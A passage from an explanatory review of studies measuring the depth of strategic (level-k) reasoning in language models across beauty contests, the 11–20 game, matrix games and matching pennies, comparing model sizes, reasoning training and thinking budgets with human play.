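The intervals weaken some of these comparisons. Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline estimate is 4.00, but its interval extends down to 0, so the fit does not show that it reasoned further than GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval has no width. Some values also recur, such as 2.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two versions and 2.46 for Gemini Flash Thinking in two versions and for people in one. Perhaps the fit jumps between a few values of τ because it works with whole numbers. If so, a very narrow interval may reflect the fitting procedure more than certainty about the model.

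The human τ of 0.00 in the baseline does not fit the guesses of Nagel's students, and it exaggerates the models' lead. A τ of about 1.1 would reproduce the students' average guess, and measured against that value, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 2.4 steps to 1.3. For the version with no stated group size, Kader and Lee used data from the study by Nagel and colleagues that included the newspaper contests, and the human τ rose to 3.01. Only o1 exceeds this value, and the other two reasoning models fall almost a full step short. Whether reasoning models go further than people therefore depends a good deal on which people they are compared with.

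Kader and Lee also compared the raw guesses, which avoids the problems of estimating τ, by testing whether one set was lower than another across the whole range. o1 guessed lower than people in the baseline, the median version and the versions with two players or an unstated number. The result was unclear at p = 1/2, and people did better at p = 4/3. This is the best evidence from the beauty contest that a reasoning model went beyond ordinary human depth. It doesn't show that o1 played better, because the prompt described the opponents as human. In Nagel's groups, an average guess of 17.5 would have missed the target by 7, about three times as far as a level-2 guess.

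### The guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford

The second test used a less familiar game, in which the two players have different roles. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a multiplier, and both players know all six numbers. A player's target is her multiplier times the other player's guess. If she misses it by a distance d, she earns

max(0, 200 − d) + max(0, 100 − d/10)

points. A perfect guess earns 300, a miss of 100 earns 190 and a miss of 200 earns 80. In the beauty contest several numbers may win against the same opponents, but here each guess by the other player has exactly one best reply.

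Suppose player 1 may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of player 2's guess. Player 2 may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times player 1's guess. Level-0 players pick at random within their limits, so their guesses average 500 and 300. At level 1, player 1 aims for half of 300 and guesses 150. Player 2 aims for one and a half times 500, which is 750, but guesses 500 because that is her upper limit.

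| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 225 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 375 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 168.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 150 |

The guesses rise and fall, so a model can't do well just by remembering that the numbers go down. In each of 100 runs, a model played all 16 versions of the game in one conversation, without feedback on its results. Kader and Lee compared the results with those of 88 people from the original experiment.

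GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not play because they had failed the preliminary questions about best responses. One question asked for the best guess if the other player guesses 500, with limits of 200 and 600 and a multiplier of 1.2 (the answer is 600). Failing such questions is weak evidence about whether the models could have predicted an opponent.

Among the remaining models, o1 reached a τ of 2.84 (interval 1.78 to 4.08), Claude 4 Sonnet 1.94 (1.29 to 2.91), Gemini Flash Thinking 1.51 (0.68 to 2.51) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.69 (0.00 to 1.43). The people reached 1.78 (0.81 to 3.00), an interval that overlaps with those of all four models. The model ranking supports the claim of a transition better than the beauty contest does, because all three reasoning models scored above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a game that probably appears little in the training data. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only standard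 model left, and only o1's interval is entirely above its own.

A simpler count gives a similar result. o1 chose the equilibrium number more often than people did in 12 of the 16 versions, Claude 4 Sonnet in 10, Gemini Flash Thinking in 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.

### The 11–20 game

The order changes again in the 11–20 game. Kader and Lee used the original rules and a costless version. In the costless version, a request of 20 pays 20 and any lower request pays 17, plus the usual bonus for undercutting the other player by one, so going below 19 costs nothing extra.

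| Player | τ, original rules | τ, costless version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) | 1.00 (0.93–1.06) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| o1 | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 1.60 (1.53–1.67) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) | 1.64 (1.57–1.70) |
| Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) | 1.89 (1.89–1.89) |
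| People | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) | 2.45 (1.16–2.45) |

Under the original rules, GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet and close behind the other two reasoning models. Many of the answers from o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were either classified as random or were requests for 20. People mostly reasoned two or three steps down from 20, and according to the estimated level shares, only Gemini Flash Thinking matched them. Shallow reasoning costs money in this game because, against people who mostly request 18 or 17, the bonus goes to requests of 17 or 16 and rarely to a request of 19.

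The costless version restores the gap between the two kinds of model, though all six remain below people. The two estimation methods give conflicting results for Gemini Flash Thinking. Its τ almost doubles, but its level shares indicate that it reasoned less deeply than before, with most answers at level 1 and far fewer at higher levels. Kader and Lee explain that the answers now form a single peak, which a Poisson distribution can fit better, so τ can rise even when a model takes fewer steps.

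Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had already found shallow play in this game with a larger sample. Between February and April 2024, they ran eight models in 1,000 separate sessions each: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four of Meta's Llama models. The prompt gave the rules without worked examples and asked for a number and a reason. GPT-4 requested 19 in practically every session, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always requested 20. The typical human request was 17.

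GPT-3.5's average request was 15.5, which looks like much deeper reasoning, but its explanations suggest that it wasn't. In one, it chose 16 because it thought the most it could earn was 36, the sum of 16 and the bonus, although a request for 19 can earn 39. Counting steps down from 20 would treat this mistake as four steps of reasoning. In some of their explanations, the two Claude models gave the bonus to the player who asks for one shekel more, so part of the level-0 play may also come from a misunderstanding.

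The explanations aren't fully reliable either. GPT-4 said it chose 19 partly because a lower request would give up guaranteed money, but it also chose 19 in the costless version, where requesting less than 19 doesn't reduce the guaranteed amount.

Gao and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence from the human answers was 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.42 for GPT-3.5, 0.42 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.39 for Llama 3 with 8 billion. Greater size evidently did not make the answers more human. Only GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on a reconstruction of the 108 original human choices and their reasons, produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one, which shows little more than that it could copy the data.

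Features of the experiment that should not matter often moved the answers by a step or more:

- In Chinese, GPT-4 requested 20 almost every time instead of 19. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.1 in Spanish and 18.1 in German.
- Claude 3 Sonnet's average request went from 19.99 in April 2024 to 19.03 in October, which would count as a move from level 0 to level 1.
- Claude 3 Opus averaged 19.0 without sample answers, 17.1 after seeing samples of 18, 19 and 20, and 13.9 after seeing samples of 11, 12 and 13.

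Kader and Lee's prompts contain worked examples, which may have influenced the models' guesses. In the baseline beauty contest, the model in the example wins with 14, close to the third step down from 50. In the p = 1/2 version, it wins with 25, exactly the first step. Copying the examples would help explain why GPT-4 looked so much shallower at p = 1/2. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also looked shallow in the version with no stated group size, where the example's winning guess is again 14.

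Gao and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to recite the rules of both games. The models recited the beauty contest's rules correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the difference in reasoning depth between the games. A further 143 Americans recruited online reasoned less deeply than the original human subjects, so the human τ of 3.14 is probably a demanding standard.

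### Models from 2025

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran the beauty contest with 28 models, including GPT-5 and several Claude 4 models. The prompt asked models to reason step by step before giving a number, so the standard models also wrote out a chain of thought. The reasoning models had large thinking budgets. Each model answered 50 times for each description of the opponents. The table shows some models' median guesses when the prompt described the opponents as human.

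| Model | Median guess |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 |
| o1 | 21 |
| o3 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 |

Apart from the two weakest models, the models guess around 20, close to the second step, and newer models do not guess lower. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, standard models that predate o1, have about the same median guesses as GPT-5. GPT-4 guessed lower than o1, while Kader and Lee found the opposite order, though the prompts and probably the model versions differed.

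These models can reason further than a median guess near 20 suggests. GPT-5 and eleven others had a median of 0 when the prompt described the opponents as AI models. The guesses against humans seem to reflect predictions of how far people will reason, and 20 is a sensible guess against people. It would have come within 5 of the target in Nagel's groups and within 7 of the winning numbers in the newspaper contests. The guesses against humans therefore don't show whether GPT-5 can reason further than GPT-4o.

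These results make it hard to maintain that strategic reasoning was virtually absent before reasoning models. Kader and Lee allow in a footnote that later standard models may have picked it up from reasoning models, but this cannot apply to models released before o1. The standard models' collapse in the guessing games is consistent with the older models having recited a famous game, but in that case the reasoning models should also have done well in the 11–20 game, and most of them did not.

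The remaining, narrower claim is that the reasoning models held up better in several less familiar games. Reasoning training may not be the cause, since each reasoning model was also newer than the standard model from the same company. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a more gradual pattern, in which larger models start with lower guesses in the beauty contest.

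 According to the same paper, models past a certain size move toward the equilibrium and away from typical human choices.

### The newest models

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on their version of the 11–20 game, but with the required depth fixed in advance. The newest models in the one-shot experiments covered here are GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested them and three open-weight models in a game of asymmetric matching pennies. The Row player wants to match the Column player, who wants to avoid a match, and one of Row's prizes is much larger than the others. In one version the prizes for Row and Column are:

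| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent. Row therefore plays Top half the time, however large the top prize is, and Column plays Left only one time in eight. Foster does not estimate depth, but the levels are easy to work out:

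- A level-1 Row player expects Left and Right equally often and chooses Top, which pays $45 on average against $15 for Bottom.
- A level-1 Column player expects $15 from either choice and is indifferent, so a level-2 Row player chooses Top as well.
- A level-2 Column player expects Top and chooses Right, so a level-3 Row player chooses Bottom.

With the large prize, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers when they could reason first but had no tool for drawing random numbers. People in the original experiment chose it 96% of the time. As Column, GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23% of the time. These choices look like one or two steps of reasoning, but a model can make such choices even after solving the game. Foster read a sample of the written reasoning and found that Claude Haiku 5.5, as Column, worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single choice in all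 20 of its sampled answers. Two of the open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, did the same in every sampled answer.

Part of the difficulty is that the models could not randomise unaided. In a separate task, Foster told them to choose one of two options with a given probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely option every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers. With a random-number tool, all three came close to the required frequencies. In the game, Luna and Haiku used the tool most of the time and came close to equilibrium. Gemini used it in only 38% of its decisions when the prize was largest, and an opponent who knew how it tended to play could still profit.

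This also matters for the 11–20 game, whose equilibrium is a mixture too. If models treat ten options as they treat two, a model that had worked out the mixture would keep requesting 15 or 16, the amounts it makes most likely. The fit that Kader and Lee used counts 15 as random. Some of the apparently random answers from o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore come from working out the equilibrium, but the estimated shares can't show whether they do.

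## Effects of model size, reasoning training and longer thinking

One language model may be stronger than another because it has more parameters, was trained to reason, thinks for longer before answering, or has a better prompt. Models from different generations usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, o1 guessed lower than GPT-4 in Kader and Lee's beauty contest, but it had both different training and time to think, and either could explain the result. A few experiments come closer to changing one factor at a time.

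### Size

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 working draft by the independent researcher Po Han Teo, compares models of six sizes from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Using one family largely rules out differences in training as an explanation for differences in play. Each model played an 18-player beauty contest with p = 2/3 at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

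At the three middle temperatures, guesses fell with each increase in model size from 0.5 to 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, as expected if larger models reason further. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042, which is the 1 in 24 probability that four numbers fall into the predicted order by chance. A single model out of order would have made the trend statistically insignificant. The hypothesis covered all six sizes, and the other two do not fit it.

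The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.91 when each parameter was stored with 4 bits, 44.51 with 8 bits and 39.16 with 16. Counted down from 50, these guesses correspond to almost ten, 0.3 and 0.6 steps. Compressing a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits discards information, so the guess near 0 can hardly come from deeper reasoning, and Teo treats it as an artefact.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 at every temperature, with practically no variation. This is only 0.3 steps down from 50, but it is exactly 100 × (2/3)², the highest number still possible after two rounds of elimination from 100. The model may therefore have taken two steps starting from 100. It is either one of the shallowest models in the family or a fairly typical two-step player, depending on whether its steps are counted from 50 or from 100.

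Jia and colleagues tested two models much further apart in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters, in their 13 matrix games. The smaller model has the higher τ in eight of them, but this doesn't mean that it reasoned further. In the three competitive games, its answers fit the statistical model no better than chance. The larger model's fit is clearly better than chance in two of the three, so it at least responded to the payoffs in those two. In the cooperation games, the prisoner's dilemmas and the games with uncertain payoffs, both models were at or very near chance, so we can't tell from these games whether the larger size led to deeper reasoning.

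### Reasoning training

In Jia and colleagues' study, reasoning models had the highest τ, alone or tied, in 12 of the 13 games. OpenAI's o3-mini came first in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The exception was the baseline prisoner's dilemma, where Granite 3.1 MoE, an IBM model with only 3 billion parameters, came first. In another game, six models had a higher τ than the people who had played it in an experiment. The table gives τ in four of the games.

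| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Cooperation, high payoff | Uncertain payoffs, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.63 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 3.55 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.43 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.20 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 4.23 |
| *Standard models* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.97 |
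| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.30 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE, 3B | 1.10 | 3.40 | 2.41 | 2.12 |

DeepSeek-R1 goes from 0.075 in the competitive game to 3.55 in the cooperation game. It would be strange if a model could think several steps ahead in one small table and not at all in another, so it is worth looking at what the games reward. In the competitive game, the payoffs for Row and Column are:

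| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, −10 | 0, 5 | −5, 8 |
| Middle | −10, 10 | 5, 0 | 8, −5 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |

A level-1 Row player expects random choices and picks Top, which pays 1.67 on average, against 1 for Middle and 0 for Bottom. A level-1 Column player picks Right, so a level-2 Row player picks Middle. Higher levels switch between Top and Middle. In equilibrium, Row plays Top 37% of the time, Middle 49% and Bottom 13%, which matches no single level. R1's answers fit the statistical model hardly better than chance, so its τ of 0.075 means they didn't follow the pattern the levels predict. This could happen for reasons other than shallow reasoning.

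The written reasoning suggests a different ranking. Jia and colleagues removed the model names from a sample of chains of thought and classified them by style. R1 usually began with what the other player would want. In one excerpt from the competitive game, it expected the other player to pursue their own highest payoff and chose Top in response. This is strategic reasoning, but only a step or two deep. o1 mostly followed the maximin rule, although its τ of 4.74 in this game is the highest in the study. That rule, which Nie and colleagues also tried on random games, picks the option with the best worst case and requires no beliefs about how the other player reasons.

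The maximin rule can also explain why o1's τ falls from 2.80 in the baseline cooperation game to 0.63 in the high-payoff version. A maximin player chooses the safe action in both games, because it pays at least 5 and the risky one may pay nothing. In the baseline game, every level from 1 upward also plays safe, so a maximin player looks like a deep reasoner. In the high-payoff version, joint risk-taking pays 20 instead of 8 and every level from 1 upward takes the risk, so a maximin player looks like a random one. A partial preference for safety could therefore produce the drop in τ without any change in depth.

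Jia and colleagues attribute R1's high scores in the cooperation games to training that favours mutual benefit. However, the fit to the baseline game treats risk-taking for the joint gain as random choice. R1's score is also hard to check because the published precision and fit values for R1 and V3 appear to be swapped. R1's τ equals o3-mini's in all three cooperation games, but the precision values that match o3-mini's are in V3's row.

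The games with uncertain payoffs don't require players to predict each other's actions. Players don't know which of two payoff tables applies, but the first action gives a higher payoff in both, whatever the other player does. In one table, the first action gives 10 or 5 and the second gives 7 or 3. In the other, the first gives 8 or 6 and the second gives 5 or 2. A high τ here shows at most that a model reliably picks the better action. Zhang and Sarkar's games avoid this problem.

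Two closer comparisons give conflicting results. R1 and V3 share a base model, and R1, which had the reasoning training, has the higher τ in 10 of the 13 games. But Jia and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate R1's output, and the Llama with 8 billion parameters has a higher τ than the ordinary Llama of that size in only four games and a lower one in seven. Either imitation did not pass on R1's advantage, or τ is too unreliable to show it.

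The effect of reasoning training is also hard to separate from that of thinking time in this study. The prompt told the models to give only their choice, without any thinking, so standard models had to answer at once, while o1, o3-mini and R1 first produced thousands of tokens (word fragments).

### Longer thinking

Jia and colleagues then prompted 13 of the models to reason step by step before answering. In both the baseline competitive game and the baseline cooperation game, τ rose for seven models and fell for six. V3 gained about as much from this prompt as R1 had from its training. Its τ rose from 0.18 to 3.27 in the baseline cooperation game and from 1.40 to 2.82 in the baseline prisoner's dilemma, where R1's τ was 2.72. But V3's τ fell from 1.30 to 0.91 in the 50:50 game with uncertain payoffs.

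In the competitive game, Claude 3 Opus's τ rose the most, from 1.13 to 4.26, and GPT-4o's fell the most, from 1.54 to 0.51. In its chain of thought, Claude corrected some misread payoffs and then applied the maximin rule. GPT-4o assumed that the other player would choose whatever hurt it most. Jia and colleagues call this assumption flawed, although it leads to the same choices as the maximin rule, which they praise in Claude and o1. The changes in τ in these cases are little evidence of whether thinking aloud makes a model consider its opponent more.

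They also found no sign that longer chains of thought were associated with better reasoning. o1 had the highest τ in the baseline competitive game with the shortest chains of the three leading models, averaging about 7,700 tokens against 11,000 for R1. In the baseline cooperation game, R1 tied with o3-mini while using 1,800 tokens to o3-mini's 6,000. But these comparisons are between different models, and the experiments didn't control chain length. A model that struggles with a game will probably think for longer and still do worse, even if the extra thinking helps. R1's long chains in the competitive game were full of repeated doubts, which is consistent with this explanation.

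A better test is to turn thinking on and off in a single model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1. In all three pairs, the thinking version scored higher for strategic depth. The score combines results from the beauty contest and the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In equilibrium, the first player ends the centipede game at once. The Claude and Gemini pairs are the best evidence so far that thinking itself matters, because each uses a single model. However, the score may rise as play gets closer to equilibrium, which can happen without a model predicting its opponents any better.

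Two newer experiments vary the amount of thinking, but they use games in which a player doesn't need to guess how far the opponent reasons. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Standard models often failed to cooperate, while reasoning models cooperated in every round. GPT 5.2 still did so with its thinking effort at the minimum, although some of its explanations were less sure. In one, it described cooperating as never worse than the alternative, when it was always better. The experiment ran only one trial per condition, so it could easily have missed small effects. Still, the result suggests that a current reasoning model needs little thought to find an action that is best against any opponent.

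Effort had a clear effect in the other experiment. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), two small versions of GPT-5 played noughts and crosses at three levels of effort against a perfect opponent.

| Model | Effort | Optimal moves | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Low | 73% | 1,055 |
| | Medium | 84% | 3,527 |
| | High | 88% | 7,248 |
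| GPT-5 mini | Low | 76% | 351 |
| | Medium | 89% | 763 |
| | High | 92% | 1,899 |

About three quarters of the gain came from raising effort from low to medium. Raising it to high roughly doubled the tokens again and added a few more points. GPT-5 mini at medium effort played about as well as nano at high effort with roughly a tenth of the tokens, so a better model can need far less thinking to play equally well. Noughts and crosses requires a player to look several moves ahead, but the player can assume best play by the opponent. In a beauty contest, the player also has to judge how many steps ahead the others will reason.

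In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) predicts that a reasoning model's limit on thinking in such games would depend on its computing budget, its training data and the amount of text it can handle at once. Any shortfall from the strategic answer should then shrink as the budget grows, and should not depend on how the prompt describes the opponent. Teo doesn't test this. In Kim's results, GPT-5 guessed about 22 against people and 0 against AI models, which is evidence against treating a model's guess of 22 as such a limit. Testing the prediction would require running one model with several budgets in a game that distinguishes the levels of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar have suitable games, but they left the reasoning mode on wherever a model had one.

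### Prompts that set the number of steps

Researchers can also make a model reason to a chosen depth by splitting the task into separate prompts. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues do this with a recursive procedure:

- At K = 1, the model receives the rules and the history of the game and makes a choice.
- At K = 2, the program first opens a new session for each opponent and asks the model to choose as that opponent would at K = 1. It then gives these predictions to the model and asks for its own choice.
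- At K = 3, each predicted opponent reasons at K = 2 and so makes predictions of its own.

K is thus one more than the number of prediction rounds. Model calls increase quickly with K. With four opponents, the published procedure requires 5 calls for one decision at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a five-player beauty contest with p = 0.8. They measured depth as the number of times 50 must be multiplied by 0.8 to reach the average first guess, or log(guess/50) / log(0.8). Without special prompting, GPT-4's depth was 0.25. Recursive prompting raised it to 1.18 at K = 2 and to 1.89 at K = 3, where the average guess was 32.8. A plain request to think step by step raised it to 1.25, slightly above the K = 2 result, so most of the gain at K = 3 required no recursion. Telling the model to predict the others' choices before making its own raised it to only 0.57.

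The claim that GPT-4 at K = 3 came close to financial newspaper readers, with a depth of 1.91, compares results from different games. The readers played with p = 2/3, where each step lowers the guess further than at p = 0.8. The comparison assumes that people would take as many steps at either value, which is far from certain because Kader and Lee's human estimates vary considerably with p. The readers' figure is also based on the average guess of a very mixed group.

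The procedure helped GPT-4 win. Over ten rounds against opponents with various prompts, it won 65% of rounds at K = 2, compared with 42% for the next best method. Going one step further, to K = 3, helped only against opponents that reasoned more deeply. It raised the win rate from 52% to 60% against opponents at K = 2, but lowered it from 82% to 77% against opponents with no special prompt. Generating more text did not explain the procedure's advantage, since a method in which the model repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer used more tokens and won only 37%.

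In games against simple programmed opponents, the procedure helped stronger models more, raising the win rate from 13% to 18% for Llama 2 7B, from 18% to 35% for GPT-3.5, and from 26% to 65% for GPT-4. The program sets the number of steps, but the model has to carry out each one, and a weak model gains little from extra steps. However, in separate games against GPT-4 opponents, GPT-3.5 with the procedure won 29% of rounds, while GPT-4 without it won 18%. The software around the models can therefore change how they rank by depth.

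In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), the model decides how many steps to reason. Each agent predicts the opponent's guess, explains the prediction, and then chooses its own guess. The model also counts the nested beliefs in its explanation, which gives a second measure of depth. Four models played the two-player beauty contest with p = 2/3, using a reworded description meant to make recall less likely.

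| Model | Average guess | Steps implied by the guess | Steps counted in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

The guesses imply that GPT-4o reasons almost three times as many steps ahead as Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet the two models' explanations contain nearly the same number of steps. Part of the gap could come from how guesses are converted to steps. With only two players, a player's own guess makes up half of the average, so the number that hits the target is half of the opponent's guess, not two thirds of it. If each step halves the guess, starting from 50, GPT-4o's 11.2 corresponds to 2.2 steps, very close to the 2.27 in its explanations, though the other three models match less well. A guess of 0 cannot lose in this game, and 10% of the students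 and 36% of the professionals in the human experiment chose it. None of the four models ever did, so their low guesses are not evidence that they understood the game.

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025), by the same team, tested 25 agent designs, most of them built on Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The designs differed in whether the agent predicted the opponent in a separate step, how detailed a biography it received, and whether it had to answer questions about what a person like itself would do. The paper measured how close the agents' average depth came to that of people. The most elaborate design brought Haiku within 0.02 steps of the human average, but more elaborate designs moved Sonnet further from it. Making the prediction a separate step had no significant effect.

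## Carrying out a given number of steps, and working out how many the opponent takes

When a program splits the reasoning into separate prompts, the researcher decides how many steps the model takes. In an ordinary game, the player has to decide this herself by estimating how far her opponent reasons. She then has to work out the choice this implies and reply to it. A model might be good at estimating the opponent's level but bad at working out the reply, or the reverse, and we couldn't tell which from its guess in a beauty contest. Zhang and Sarkar can separate the two skills because they told the model the opponent's level in some trials and showed it only past moves in others.

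### When the prompt gives the opponent's level

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct reply took between 1 and 10 steps, and each model played each combination of game and level 20 times. Two of the games were the modified 11–20 game and Ring 11–20. The other two were:

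- **All-pay auction.** Two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids whether or not they win. If they tie, each receives 6. Level 0 bids nothing, and each further level bids one more than the last.
- **Nash demand game.** Two players each demand from 1 to 20 out of a pool of 20. If the demands fit into the pool, both players get what they asked for. If not, the player who demanded less gets 80% of her demand and the other gets nothing. Level 0 demands 20, and each further level demands one less, down to 11. The best reply to 11 is 9, because 9 fits into the pool and pays in full, while 10 would pay only 8.

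The table gives the share of exactly correct answers when the prompt described the opponent's level, with the share within one step in brackets.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% (99%) | 54% (100%) | 49% (91%) | 41% (98%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% (96%) | 93% (100%) | 84% (94%) | 86% (98%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% (97%) | 88% (96%) | 88% (90%) | 71% (81%) |
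| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% (100%) | 91% (100%) | 87% (89%) | 87% (89%) |

Three of the models usually gave exactly the right answer at depths well beyond the two or three steps typical of people. The ring game is the best evidence that they took the steps one by one. A model that kept subtracting 3 would have been right at only three of the nine depths that count in that game, but Qwen and DeepSeek were right in about 86% of trials. Gemma did worse at depths 9 and 10.

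When the correct reply required more than four steps, Sonnet usually stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar examined the sequence of choices in each chain of thought and found that Sonnet's individual steps were sound but that it took the wrong number of them. For example, against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the full sequence is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, and the correct reply to 60 is 58. If Sonnet stops the sequence at 62, it expects the opponent to request 62 and requests 60 itself. The opponent also requests 60, so Sonnet receives 60 instead of 82. It would have received 70 by requesting the maximum.

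This error probably has little to do with a limit on depth. For opponents up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent's thinking in words, for example as someone who assumes the other player is naive. From level 4 on, it gave the level as a number and explained that a player at each level best-responds to a player one level below. Sonnet's errors begin at level 4, when the wording changes, and remain about one step in size through depth 10. Sonnet may have started counting from the wrong player. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the depth.

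In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) ran an earlier, similar test on eight older models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. They told each model its opponents' reasoning level and checked its reply in three games. Most models could reply correctly at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the standard ones. The models did worst in the beauty contest, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute to arithmetic.

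Their beauty contest had 11 players, p = 0.9 and a range from 1,250 to 8,761. Level 0 guesses the midpoint, 5,005.5, and the next three levels are about 4,505, 4,054 and 3,649. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the exact value. Accuracy often rose considerably when they widened this margin to 10%, which they attribute to calculation errors. But each level is 10% below the previous one, so an answer one step too deep is right at the edge of the wider margin. Some of the gain could therefore come from models that miscounted the steps, as Sonnet did.

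A model could also lose marks for calculating more exactly than the scoring does. The prompt said the average includes the player's own number. A model that accounts for this multiplies by about 0.891 at each step instead of 0.9, and after six steps its answer is 5.8% below the answer scored as correct.

The third game, after the beauty contest and the original 11–20 game, was a matrix game that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli made up so that models could not have memorised it. It has no story and no name. The model picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. The rows and columns below follow the order in which the chain of best replies reaches them, with column L, which it never reaches, at the end:

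| | K | N | O | P | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 72 | 81 | 48 | 77 | 41 | 63 |
| B | 77 | 18 | 84 | 30 | 22 | 56 |
| D | 73 | 82 | 24 | 92 | 26 | 37 |
| E | 45 | 19 | 85 | 32 | 91 | 26 |
| F | 58 | 67 | 25 | 94 | 83 | 48 |
| A | 75 | 39 | 8 | 18 | 96 | 27 |

A level-0 opponent picks columns at random, and the best reply is C, which has an average payoff of 63.7. A level-1 opponent expects random rows and picks K, the column with the highest average, so the best reply is B. A level-2 opponent expects C and picks N, so the best reply is D. Against levels 3, 4 and 5, the best replies are E, F and A. The game is a good test up to level 5 because each level has a different best reply. From level 6 on, the best reply alternates between F and A, so it only separates odd levels from even ones.

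Success in this game is good evidence that models can follow a chain of best replies they have not seen before. However, the two players always receive the same amount, so the game tests whether a model can predict a partner, which may be easier than predicting a rival.

### When the model sees only past moves

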